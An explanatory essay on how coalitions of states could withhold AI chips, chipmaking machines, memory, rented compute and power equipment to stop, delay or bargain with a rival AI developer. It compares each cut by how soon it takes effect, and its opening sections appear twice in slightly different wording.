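# Coalition embargoes on computing power against a leading AI developer

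## What a compute embargo is and whom it would target

A compute embargo is a coordinated refusal to supply a state or company with specialised AI chips, the means to make or power them, or remote use of them. Its advocates have in mind roughly the case of a government with convincing evidence that a rival will have transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, within about two years. The government cannot catch up in that time and does not want a war, but it and a few other states control much of what the rival's data centres need. With an embargo, they would try to stop the rival by refusing to supply it.

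Nobody knows how soon a government might face this choice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that the estimated dates have since moved much closer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If those extrapolations hold, a two-year warning is already due.

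### Compute, takeoff and decisive advantage

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment on AI systems. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and a single large run can take three months or more. Inference means running the finished model, whether for a paying customer or for the developer's own research. Experiments test whether new ideas work and are usually far smaller than a full training run. An embargo limits the target's total compute but does little to control how the target divides it among these uses, so a developer short of chips can turn customers away and keep its research going.

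A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before because AI systems do much of the research that improves them. Chan and colleagues use the older term "intelligence explosion" for years of advances compressed into months or less. Better systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which in turn produces better systems. In a software-only takeoff, this loop runs through improvements in algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two channels in the loop: AI systems become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and each unit of compute yields more research on the tasks they already do. Inference compute is the kind that matters for automating research.

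The distinction between new chips and those the target already has is probably the most important one for an embargo. Refusing to sell chips cuts the flow of new ones, but the target keeps its installed base, the chips it already owns or controls. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. An embargo would come too late if such a workforce could sustain a takeoff on existing chips, but would hold it back if progress required ever larger experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

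A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. People use the phrase loosely, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could, for example, wreck an adversary's infrastructure with an AI-built cyberweapon, but would still have to fear its nuclear missiles. A strategic monopoly, the only one of the two that is fully decisive, would remove that fear too, perhaps because AI had located every missile submarine or made a missile shield that works.

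It is uncertain whether AI could make a successful first strike possible. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such an attack, and that even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. Mistaken beliefs probably matter for embargoes too, because a coalition acts on what it believes about the target, and it may be wrong.

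## What a compute embargo is and whom it would target

A compute embargo is a coordinated refusal to supply a state or company with specialised AI chips, the means to make or power them, or remote access to them. Its advocates broadly imagine a government with convincing evidence that a rival will have transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, within about two years. The government cannot catch up in that time and does not want a war, but it and a few other states control much of what the rival's data centres need. They could use an embargo to try to stop the rival.

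Nobody knows how soon a government might face this choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that the estimated dates have since become much earlier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If those extrapolations hold, a warning two years in advance would have to come around mid-2026.

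### Compute, takeoff and decisive advantage

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment on AI systems. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a large amount of data, and a single large run can take three months or more. Inference means running the finished model, for paying customers or for the developer's own research. Experiments are trial runs, usually far smaller than a full training run, that researchers use to test whether a new idea works. An embargo limits the target's total compute but does little to control how the target divides it among these uses, so a developer short of chips can turn customers away and keep its research going.

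A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before because AI systems do much of the research that improves them. Chan and colleagues use the older term "intelligence explosion" for years of advances compressed into months or less. Better systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better systems. In a software-only takeoff, this loop runs through algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two channels in the loop: AI systems become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and each unit of compute yields more research on the tasks they already do. The relevant compute for automating research is inference compute.

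The distinction between new chips and the installed base, meaning the chips a developer already owns or controls, is probably the most important one for an embargo. Refusing to sell chips cuts the flow of new ones but leaves the target its installed base. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs. An embargo would come too late if such a workforce could sustain a takeoff on existing chips, but it would be effective if progress required ever larger experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed.

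A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. People use the phrase loosely, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws a distinction that helps make it more precise. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck an adversary's infrastructure with an AI-enabled cyberweapon, but would still have to fear the adversary's nuclear missiles. Only a "strategic monopoly" is fully decisive, because it would also remove the nuclear threat, perhaps through AI that locates every missile submarine or produces a working missile shield.

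It is unclear whether AI could make a successful first strike possible. Rendall and colleagues report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive task) would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Unjustified fear could also lead to an embargo, since a coalition acts on what it believes about the target.

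### The rival AI deployment problem

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, called the government's predicament the "rival AI deployment problem". In his version, an actor has highly convincing evidence that a rival has a more than 75% chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years. He deliberately simplifies the problem by assuming that one system arrives suddenly, that states are in charge, and that each state knows how far along its rival is. He finds a gradual arrival more plausible and concedes that the assumption about knowledge is shaky. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than the United States expected, Western intelligence missed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in the late 1950s the United States overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. With intelligence of that quality, a coalition could easily begin an embargo unnecessarily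 or too late.

He sees three possible responses: acquiescence, an agreement before deployment, and coercion. Acquiescence avoids a conflict but lets the rival decide which safety precautions to take and how to use the system. Great powers have accepted this before, as when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was acquiring the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. An agreement before deployment would have two main clauses. One would forbid deployment until the developer can prove that the system is aligned (that it pursues the goals people intend), and the other would set out what the system may do. Commitment is difficult because each side needs a way to check that the other is keeping its word. Coercion ranges from sanctions through clandestine operations to the threat of military strikes, all of which were used against Iran's nuclear programme. Sanctions helped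 to bring Tehran to the nuclear deal, the Stuxnet worm destroyed a good part of Iran's centrifuges, and Israel threatened to bomb.

A compute embargo is a type of sanction, and Belfield sorts sanctions by what they cut off. Financial sanctions stop banks from lending to the target or handling its payments. Trade sanctions stop goods, whether a narrow class such as semiconductors or a very broad range. Digital sanctions, which he considered novel, deny the target access to compute or data located abroad. For instance, a government could order its cloud companies to refuse service to the target. When he wrote, three American providers had at least 60% of the world cloud market. A compute embargo combines trade and digital sanctions, and financial sanctions may help to enforce it.

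The digital kind already exists. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American export licences for the most advanced chips.

Belfield judged that sanctions are more likely to delay a determined adversary than to prevent it from getting what it wants. Stubborn states have put up with years of economic pain, and richer and more powerful targets feel it less. He also thought that the side imposing sanctions is tempted to escalate when they fail. He considered an agreement before deployment the least bad option.

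That judgement is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on sanctions on money, oil and ordinary goods, which a target can usually get from someone else. Advanced chips have fewer sellers, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. The main empirical question about a compute embargo is whether such a narrow supply chain changes the usual result.

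### Who would impose it, and on whom

In one configuration, the United States and its allies act against China, as they have in part since 2022 through export controls. The United States gains a longer lead, and its allies gain security and a share in American technology. Together they control the design of most leading chips, their fabrication in Taiwan, the Dutch lithography machines and most of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips require. The American and Chinese camps overlap, however. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* describes how Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group that implicitly targets China, and three weeks later went to Shanghai to join China's rival organisation as a founding member.

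Middle powers, states with real economic or technological weight but no leading AI developer, could also act against a superpower, including the United States, to gain access to its AI or some protection from domination by it. They control the manufacturing stages, above all Taiwanese fabrication, Dutch lithography and Korean memory, but much less of the chip design and cloud computing. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to build superintelligence. It argues that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington shuts them out, but admits that this is far outside current political debate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that none of these states can match American or Chinese AI alone. Some have begun to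 act together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU in favour of measures to control frontier models. Chatham House treats the statement as only a call to action, far short of a threat to withhold supplies.

The remaining configuration is a broad coalition that includes both superpowers, against a holdout. Everyone who fears an uncontrolled superintelligence gains, and the coalition controls nearly the whole supply chain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants superintelligence work halted, argues that no country outside the coalition could then produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The holdout might be a state that invites unregulated developers in, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a "compute haven". It might also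 be a company, but a company needs a host. MIRI's draft rules would forbid members' citizens and firms to fund, house or equip banned research anywhere, so an embargo on a company soon becomes a dispute with the government that shelters it.

This list does not include a Chinese embargo against the United States because China has less to withhold, though Belfield thought it could manage limited trade sanctions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a fictional scenario that illustrates what China might do instead. The scenario assumes that the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and that an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears an American takeoff and threatens war. The two governments then settle on an arrangement under which China mostly monitors the United States.

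### Stop, delay, keep a lead, bargain

Some advocates of an embargo may want to stop the target, while others may want to delay it or keep a lead over it. In a hypothetical case, the target is 24 months from a takeoff and the coalition's own leading developer is 20 months away. An embargo then pushes the target back to 30 months and leaves the coalition's developer where it was. The embargo has failed to stop the target, but it has delayed it by six months and extended the coalition's lead from four months to ten. If the target retaliates and slows the coalition's developer to 26 months, the delay is still six months, but the lead is back to four.

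Stopping is the most demanding aim, because the coalition has to deal with the chips the target already has as well as new supplies. MIRI relies partly on chips wearing out and going out of date, which shrinks an outsider's stock of useful hardware. It acknowledges that better algorithms could cancel the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take a compute-poor state many years. That may be right, but the argument does not carry over to a target that starts with a large stock of chips, as China or the United States would.

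Delay helps only if the coalition uses the time well. Six months might allow for safety research, defences or a negotiation, but if nobody does any of these, the same danger arrives six months later. The aim of keeping a lead is relative, has no natural end point, and lets the coalition keep racing. This is the aim that American leaders tend to voice. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Donald Trump's insistence that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Such an embargo gives the target another reason to fear that the coalition will reach a decisive advantage first.

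A coalition can use an embargo to bargain only if it is willing to lift it. Sanctions on Iran led to an agreement because the sanctioning countries offered relief. But lifting a compute embargo restores the target's supply of chips, so a coalition that reaches a deal gives up some of the delay it had gained. Forethought's plan is a bargain of this kind, in which the middle powers would keep supplying the United States as long as they had access to its best AI.

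Governments rarely say which of these aims they have, and may not have decided. The stated purpose of the November 2026 rule is to stop Chinese firms from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) presents the rule as a limit on China's ability to train its best models, which fits the aim of delay and the aim of a lead equally well. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the rule came out just as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping, and that he often threatens punitive technology measures before such meetings. The rule may therefore also have been a bargaining move.

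### How it differs from sabotage and from a pause

An embargo leaves the target's existing machines running, whereas sabotage damages them. An embargo also works slowly, and the coalition can reverse it. Destroying a data centre is quick and irreversible, and the victim is likely to treat it as an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. In their scheme, chip controls serve a separate purpose, keeping AI hardware away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

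A coalition may want to combine an embargo with other measures. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty lists sanctions and asset restrictions among the steps open to states, and allows narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Forethought suggests that the middle powers might demand kill switches on American data centres in return for continued chip supplies. They would worry that the United States, once it had superintelligence, would no longer need the supplies and could ignore an embargo.

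In a mutually agreed pause, members limit their own development, whereas an embargo requires only the suppliers' consent and lets them keep building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a pause that would bind members as well as others until developers can proceed safely. MIRI's plan also includes an embargo, under which members would deny chips to every state that stays out. Those states could end the embargo by joining on the same terms as everyone else, and would then get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters. A coalition that wants to keep a lead cannot make that offer, because equal terms would end its lead.

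## What can be withheld, and how soon each cut is felt

A coalition can cut off an AI developer at many steps in the supply chain, from chip design software to the data centre's power line. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts only one to three companies at many of these steps, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers. A handful of governments could therefore block most steps. Timing is the harder problem, because some cuts would affect the target's data centres within weeks and others only after years.

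How soon an embargo affects chip output depends largely on whether chipmakers use up the withheld input or can keep using it for years. Memory and chemicals go into every batch of chips, so a factory that loses its supplier stops when its stocks run out. A lithography machine works for many years. Suppose a chipmaker owns 100 and had planned to buy 25 more each year. After a three-year embargo it has 100 machines instead of 175, so its output is 43% below plan but no lower than when the embargo began.

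Most cuts likewise leave existing computing capacity in place and stop only its growth. The main exceptions are rented compute and electricity, which a supplier can switch off. Growth still matters a great deal. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a developer that matched the record and then added no capacity for two years would fall behind by a factor of about eleven. The record for single sites is only a rough guide to a developer's total compute, but the gap would probably be large on any measure.

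### Design software and lithography machines

Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip. The market is dominated by two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and by Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but does much of its work in the United States. Washington could therefore withhold most of the world's best design software. The target would keep its existing copies and finished designs, so factories could go on making current chips. It would have trouble with the next generation, because the software has to match each new manufacturing process. The effect would probably take a year or two to appear. Chinese software and pirated copies are partial substitutes.

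Lithography is the best-known chokepoint, meaning a stage that very few suppliers control and that buyers cannot easily replace. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes the two relevant types of machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and ASML dominates that market, with Japan's Nikon as its only competitor. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes them, at a rate of about 70 a year.

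EUV machines are so hard to build because their light has a very short wavelength. A laser produces the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each of them twice, which heats the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, each with hundreds of layers only nanometres thick. Only the German company Zeiss makes these mirrors. The light source has more than 450,000 components, and only Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, can build it, using lasers from the German company Trumpf.

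A state that wanted to copy the machine would need to master all of these parts and get them to work together reliably. Drawings would not be enough, because ASML's engineers, who work alongside the machines in customers' factories, have skills that can be learned only through practice. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the tin nozzle. The main proposed alternative, nanoimprint, stamps the pattern onto the silicon instead of projecting it. Canon has invested in it for years, but the stamps wear out too quickly.

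*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the AI chip supply chain. This seems plausible for a country that starts from nothing and wants to match every stage, but China has a head start and may settle for worse machines that it can build in larger numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait.

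Export controls have barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, but a coalition could still tighten the embargo on DUV machines. These can produce fairly advanced chips if the factory prints each layer in several passes, which takes longer and causes more defects. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing DUV machines in China, though the Dutch government has formally rejected it. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China has stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If that is right, a ban on new machines would hardly reduce Chinese output before about 2030. Chinese buyers had plenty of notice, and by Dylan's account they made up 70% of DUV immersion sales in 2024.

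### Why a cut in servicing works sooner

A ban on servicing affects the machines the target already has. It would stop maintenance, software updates and spare parts for the more than 300 DUV machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The machines would keep running at first, but as parts wore and alignment drifted, the yield (the share of chips on each silicon disc, or wafer, that work) would fall.

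IO+ estimates that yields would degrade after 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. A target could extend that period by taking parts from some machines to keep others running, hiring former ASML staff, or reserving its best machines for AI chips. A factory that already depends on many passes per layer has less room for error, which would help the coalition. The estimate is a reasonable guess, and a coalition with a two-year deadline could count on little more than a gradual loss of output before then.

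Both kinds of ban cost the Netherlands money and could speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and warns that Chinese engineers might take machines apart to copy them. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, and that its finance chief warned the MATCH Act would accelerate China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right, since a chipmaker that cannot get its Dutch machines repaired has a strong reason to help a local supplier improve.

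A ban on lithography machines would be much harder to use against the United States. Most of the advanced machines that print chips for American companies are in Taiwan, so a Dutch ban limited to the United States would affect only the factories on American soil. A ban that also covered Taiwan would cut off chips for everybody. Washington could also respond by withholding the light source from San Diego that ASML needs to build EUV machines.

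### Fabrication

A factory turns a chip design into silicon by repeating the printing, etching and coating steps many times. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of this work for AI chips. Its share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The next four companies were Samsung of South Korea with 5.9%, SMIC of China with 5.4%, UMC of Taiwan with 3.9% and GlobalFoundries of the United States with 3.2%, according to the Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

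These shares cover all chips, and they understate TSMC's position in AI because neither UMC nor GlobalFoundries makes the most advanced ones. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were also running at full capacity in that quarter. A customer that TSMC turned away could go to Samsung or Intel, but would have to adapt its design to a different process, which usually takes a year or more.

Processing an advanced wafer takes roughly three months, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. If Taiwan refused new orders for a target but delivered the chips already in production, supplies would continue for perhaps four months. If it also held back finished chips, supplies would stop at once. Either way, the target's data centres would be short of new chips within months. TSMC's factory in Arizona, which is under US jurisdiction, would give American developers some protection. But it is much smaller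 than the company's operations in Taiwan, and it also depends on Dutch machines and imported chemicals.

Japan's strongest lever is probably photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that a factory spreads on each wafer before printing. Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist. It spoils, so chipmakers cannot store several years' supply as they can with machines, and they would feel a cut within months. The cut would also affect every product a factory makes, unless Japan could restrict it to factories that work mainly for the target.

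Taiwan would suffer badly from refusing to supply American companies. Semiconductors make up about a fifth of its economy. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $46.72 billion, with 68% from high-performance computing. That is nearly $32 billion, although the category includes more than AI and not all of its buyers are American. Smartphones provided another 21% of TSMC's revenue, so a complete stoppage at its factories would also leave phone makers around the world without processors.

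### Memory, packaging and servers

An AI processor is only useful if it gets data quickly enough, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. HBM is a special form of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Three companies supply nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue and Samsung had 33%, while America's Micron had 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

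*삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung passed SK hynix in HBM sales in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. This makes little difference to an embargo, because South Korea has jurisdiction over both companies. It could withhold about five-sixths of the world's HBM supply, and the United States could withhold most of the rest.

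High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is already scarce, and the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). If South Korea refused to supply American companies, Micron could not make up the difference, and finished processors would pile up without memory. The effect would reach data centres within weeks or a few months, depending on stocks. Designers can build AI chips that use ordinary memory, but these are slower at many tasks, and existing chips designed for HBM cannot simply switch to it.

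China's best hope of a substitute is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Its share of all DRAM revenue rose from 7% in the second quarter of 2026 to 9% in the third. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) also reports a forecast that the share may fall again as the Korean companies deliver their newest HBM. CXMT has grown mainly by selling commodity memory. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) describes CXMT's plans for a second factory in Beijing, which would raise the company's capacity to around 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. Wafer capacity is a poor measure of quality, but a company of that size could fail at HBM several times and keep trying. A memory embargo on China is likely to be more effective in the next two years than in the following five.

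Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a common base. TSMC does much of the most advanced packaging, mainly in Taiwan, so Taiwan could block chips made in another country by refusing to package them. Specialists such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States can do some of the same work, and a packaging plant is easier to build than a chip factory. A refusal could therefore be effective for a year or two, but probably not much longer.

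Server assembly gives a coalition even less leverage. Foxconn and other Taiwanese companies build a large part of the world's AI servers, but they have factories in several countries, including Mexico and the United States. Taiwan could order its companies to stop, but a host government might then take over the factory or bring in a competitor, and the work does not require rare machines. A cutoff would cause delays of weeks or months while the target found another assembler.

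### Finished chips, data centres and rented compute

The most direct measure against a target that buys foreign AI chips, such as China, is to stop selling it those chips. The United States can forbid the sale of chips designed by Nvidia and other American companies, even when they are made in Taiwan. It does so partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The cut takes effect within weeks or months. The target can still install the chips it has in stock, but after that it can add computing power only by making chips itself or smuggling them in.

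A coalition that targeted the United States could not use this method, because Nvidia and its American customers answer to the US government. It would have to stop production earlier in the supply chain, in Taiwan or South Korea. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows the scale of the computing power at stake. As of November 2026, the largest site it tracks is Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle in Indiana, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three is uncertain.

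New Carlisle is due to reach about 1,925 MW in 2028. An embargo that began now would leave its operators the existing 1,037 MW and threaten the other 888 MW. A coalition would have little opportunity to delay construction, since the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But operators need the chips only towards the end, so the coalition could wait until a site was nearly complete and still prevent most of it from being useful.

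Rented compute can be withheld fastest. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, immediately cutting off the customer's capacity. Customers who have kept copies of their models and data can move elsewhere, but finding thousands of free AI chips at short notice is difficult when all developers want more. The disruption might last weeks for a small customer and much longer for a large one. A licence requirement, as in the American rule of November 2026, allows a government to reduce access gradually instead of ending it suddenly.

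The United States has far more power than anyone else to close developers' data-centre accounts, since most of the large AI data centres are on its territory and its companies run many of those abroad. Closing American developers' accounts abroad would do them little harm. But each time Washington uses this power, it gives other governments a reason to move their computing to local providers.

### Fuel and electricity

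Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW). The IEA puts this at about 1.5% of world demand and expects data centre consumption to roughly double to 950 terawatt-hours by 2030. Because the share is so small, withholding energy would target AI poorly. A government short of power can close factories and ration households before it cuts power to its data centres, so the coalition would have to do great harm to everyone else first.

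The United States produces more natural gas than it uses and burns a lot of it for electricity. China imports large amounts of oil and gas, but it generates most of its power from coal, much of it domestic, and from hydro, wind, solar and nuclear. A fuel embargo on China would hit transport and the chemical industry well before it hit AI. Neither country imports more than a small share of its electricity, so a coalition could cut off little of it. Plentiful power would also help China withstand a chip embargo, because it could make up for less efficient chips by running more of them.

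Some smaller states, such as Singapore, generate nearly all their electricity from imported gas. If a state like that became a haven for an unregulated developer, its suppliers could threaten its data centres within days or weeks by cutting off gas. Doing so would also threaten its hospitals and water supply, which makes a gas cutoff hard to justify when the same coalition could withhold chips instead.

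A single data centre might try to get around a power cut by generating its own electricity. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* gives a rough estimate that 10,000 of the most advanced chips would need about one tank truck of diesel a day, and 200,000 chips about 20. A country with its own oil could manage 20 trucks a day with little trouble, but if a holdout imports its diesel, deliveries on that scale would be easy to see and stop.

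Taiwan is the most important fuel importer here, although it would more likely join the coalition than be its target. It imports about 95% of its energy. Arab48's *كيف تجنّبت صناعة الرقائق في تايوان أخطر أزمة اقتصاديّة في تاريخها؟* (2026) puts liquefied natural gas at more than 42% of Taiwan's electricity generation and coal at about 39%. The island's gas reserves cover only 12 days, compared with about three weeks in Japan and a month in South Korea. The government plans to raise storage to 24 days by 2027.

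The 2026 war between the United States and Iran tested Taiwan's gas supply. Iranian attacks halted production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and spot prices nearly doubled. Taiwan had no power cuts. Arab48 attributes this to the island's wealth, since $597 billion of foreign reserves let it outbid poorer countries for cargoes on the open market, and reports that the United States became its largest gas supplier in April. *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu, 2026) reported in June that shipments from Qatar might not resume until early September, so the island had to manage without them for months.

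Taiwan then lost some of its oil supply as well. Saudi Aramco could not deliver its September and October cargoes after an attack on a pipeline, and Taiwan's state oil company again bought replacements, according to Infobae's *Taiwán afirma que su suministro de gas y petróleo está "asegurado"* (2026). The company said in October that supplies were secure until the end of the year. The government proposed a supplementary budget of about $12.9 billion to hold energy prices down.

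This is fairly good evidence that a rich importer can survive the loss of one major supplier while others are willing to sell. It does not apply to a blockade, which stops every ship whatever the buyer offers. Fakti.bg's *Тайван разширява подготовката си за запазване на енергийните доставки*, which relays reporting by the *New York Times*, notes that all three of Taiwan's gas terminals are on the west coast, facing China. The east coast lacks the ports and roads to replace them. Officials are considering floating terminals and a longer life for nuclear plants. Until those measures are in place, a blockade could force Taiwan to choose between powering chip factories and homes within about two weeks. Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running, but the coalition and its target would both lose their supply of new chips.

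### Turbines, transformers and batteries

A developer with enough fuel still needs equipment to generate power and deliver it to the chips. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch. Waiting times vary by model and maker, but buyers in 2025 commonly faced waits of several years for a large turbine and two to four years for a large transformer, which changes the voltage between the grid and the data centre.

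With queues this long, refusing new orders would have no effect for years. To get faster results, a coalition would have to cancel orders the target had already placed. It could give the target's place in the queue to another waiting buyer, so the supplier would lose little money. Most of the other levers on the list cost the supplier a large share of its sales.

The United States is more exposed here than on fuel. It imports many of its large transformers, and its developers have turned to on-site gas generators because grid connections take so long. The IEA expects such generators to supply 15 to 27 GW to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. For reliable supply, their capacity has to exceed demand by 30% to 70%, which increases the number of turbines each site needs. German and Japanese companies together could slow this expansion, though GE Vernova would still supply its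 home market.

China has leverage of its own because it dominates battery production and supplies critical inputs for power electronics. It could also use this leverage to retaliate. When thousands of chips start or stop a calculation together, an AI data centre's load can change by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. Operators increasingly install batteries to absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. If China withheld supplies, American operators could pay more for Korean or Japanese batteries, but new sites would probably open later.

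China makes most of the power equipment it needs, including transformers, and depends on foreign companies mainly for the most efficient large turbines. It can build coal plants, solar farms and transmission lines without those turbines. A power-equipment embargo would therefore be more effective against the United States than against China, but it would not shut down data centres already running in either country.

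### The cuts compared

The times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that the suppliers comply fully and that the target has had no special warning, except where the table mentions a stockpile.

| Input | Who could withhold it | Time to effect | Substitutes | Damage to the withholder and to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Mainly the United States | Minutes to weeks | The target's own chips; providers outside the coalition | Lost cloud revenue; foreign customers move to local providers |
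| Finished AI chips | United States; Taiwan at the factory | Weeks to months, for growth only | Domestic chips; smuggling | Lost sales for designers; little direct harm to consumers |
| Fabrication | Taiwan; South Korea in part | Up to about four months | Samsung, Intel, TSMC in Arizona; SMIC for China | Severe for Taiwan if the target is the United States; phones and other electronics suffer in a full stoppage |
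| Photoresist | Japan | Months | Few at the most advanced level | Lost sales for Japan; hits all products of the affected factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea; United States | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Micron for American buyers; CXMT later for China; slower memory | Large for South Korea if it refuses American buyers |
| Packaging and servers | Taiwan; United States in part | Weeks to months | Other packaging firms; assembly in other countries | Moderate for Taiwan; delays for other customers |
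| Design software | United States | Perhaps one to two years | Existing or pirated copies; Chinese software | Lost licences; an incentive to develop rivals |
| Servicing of chipmaking machines | Netherlands, United States, Japan | Gradual; 12 to 18 months in one unsourced estimate | Parts from other machines; local engineers | Lost service revenue; machines copied; shortages of ordinary chips |
| New lithography machines | Netherlands and Japan; United States through components | Years; three or more with China's reported stockpile | Several passes with older machines; Chinese machines later | Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales, together with servicing |
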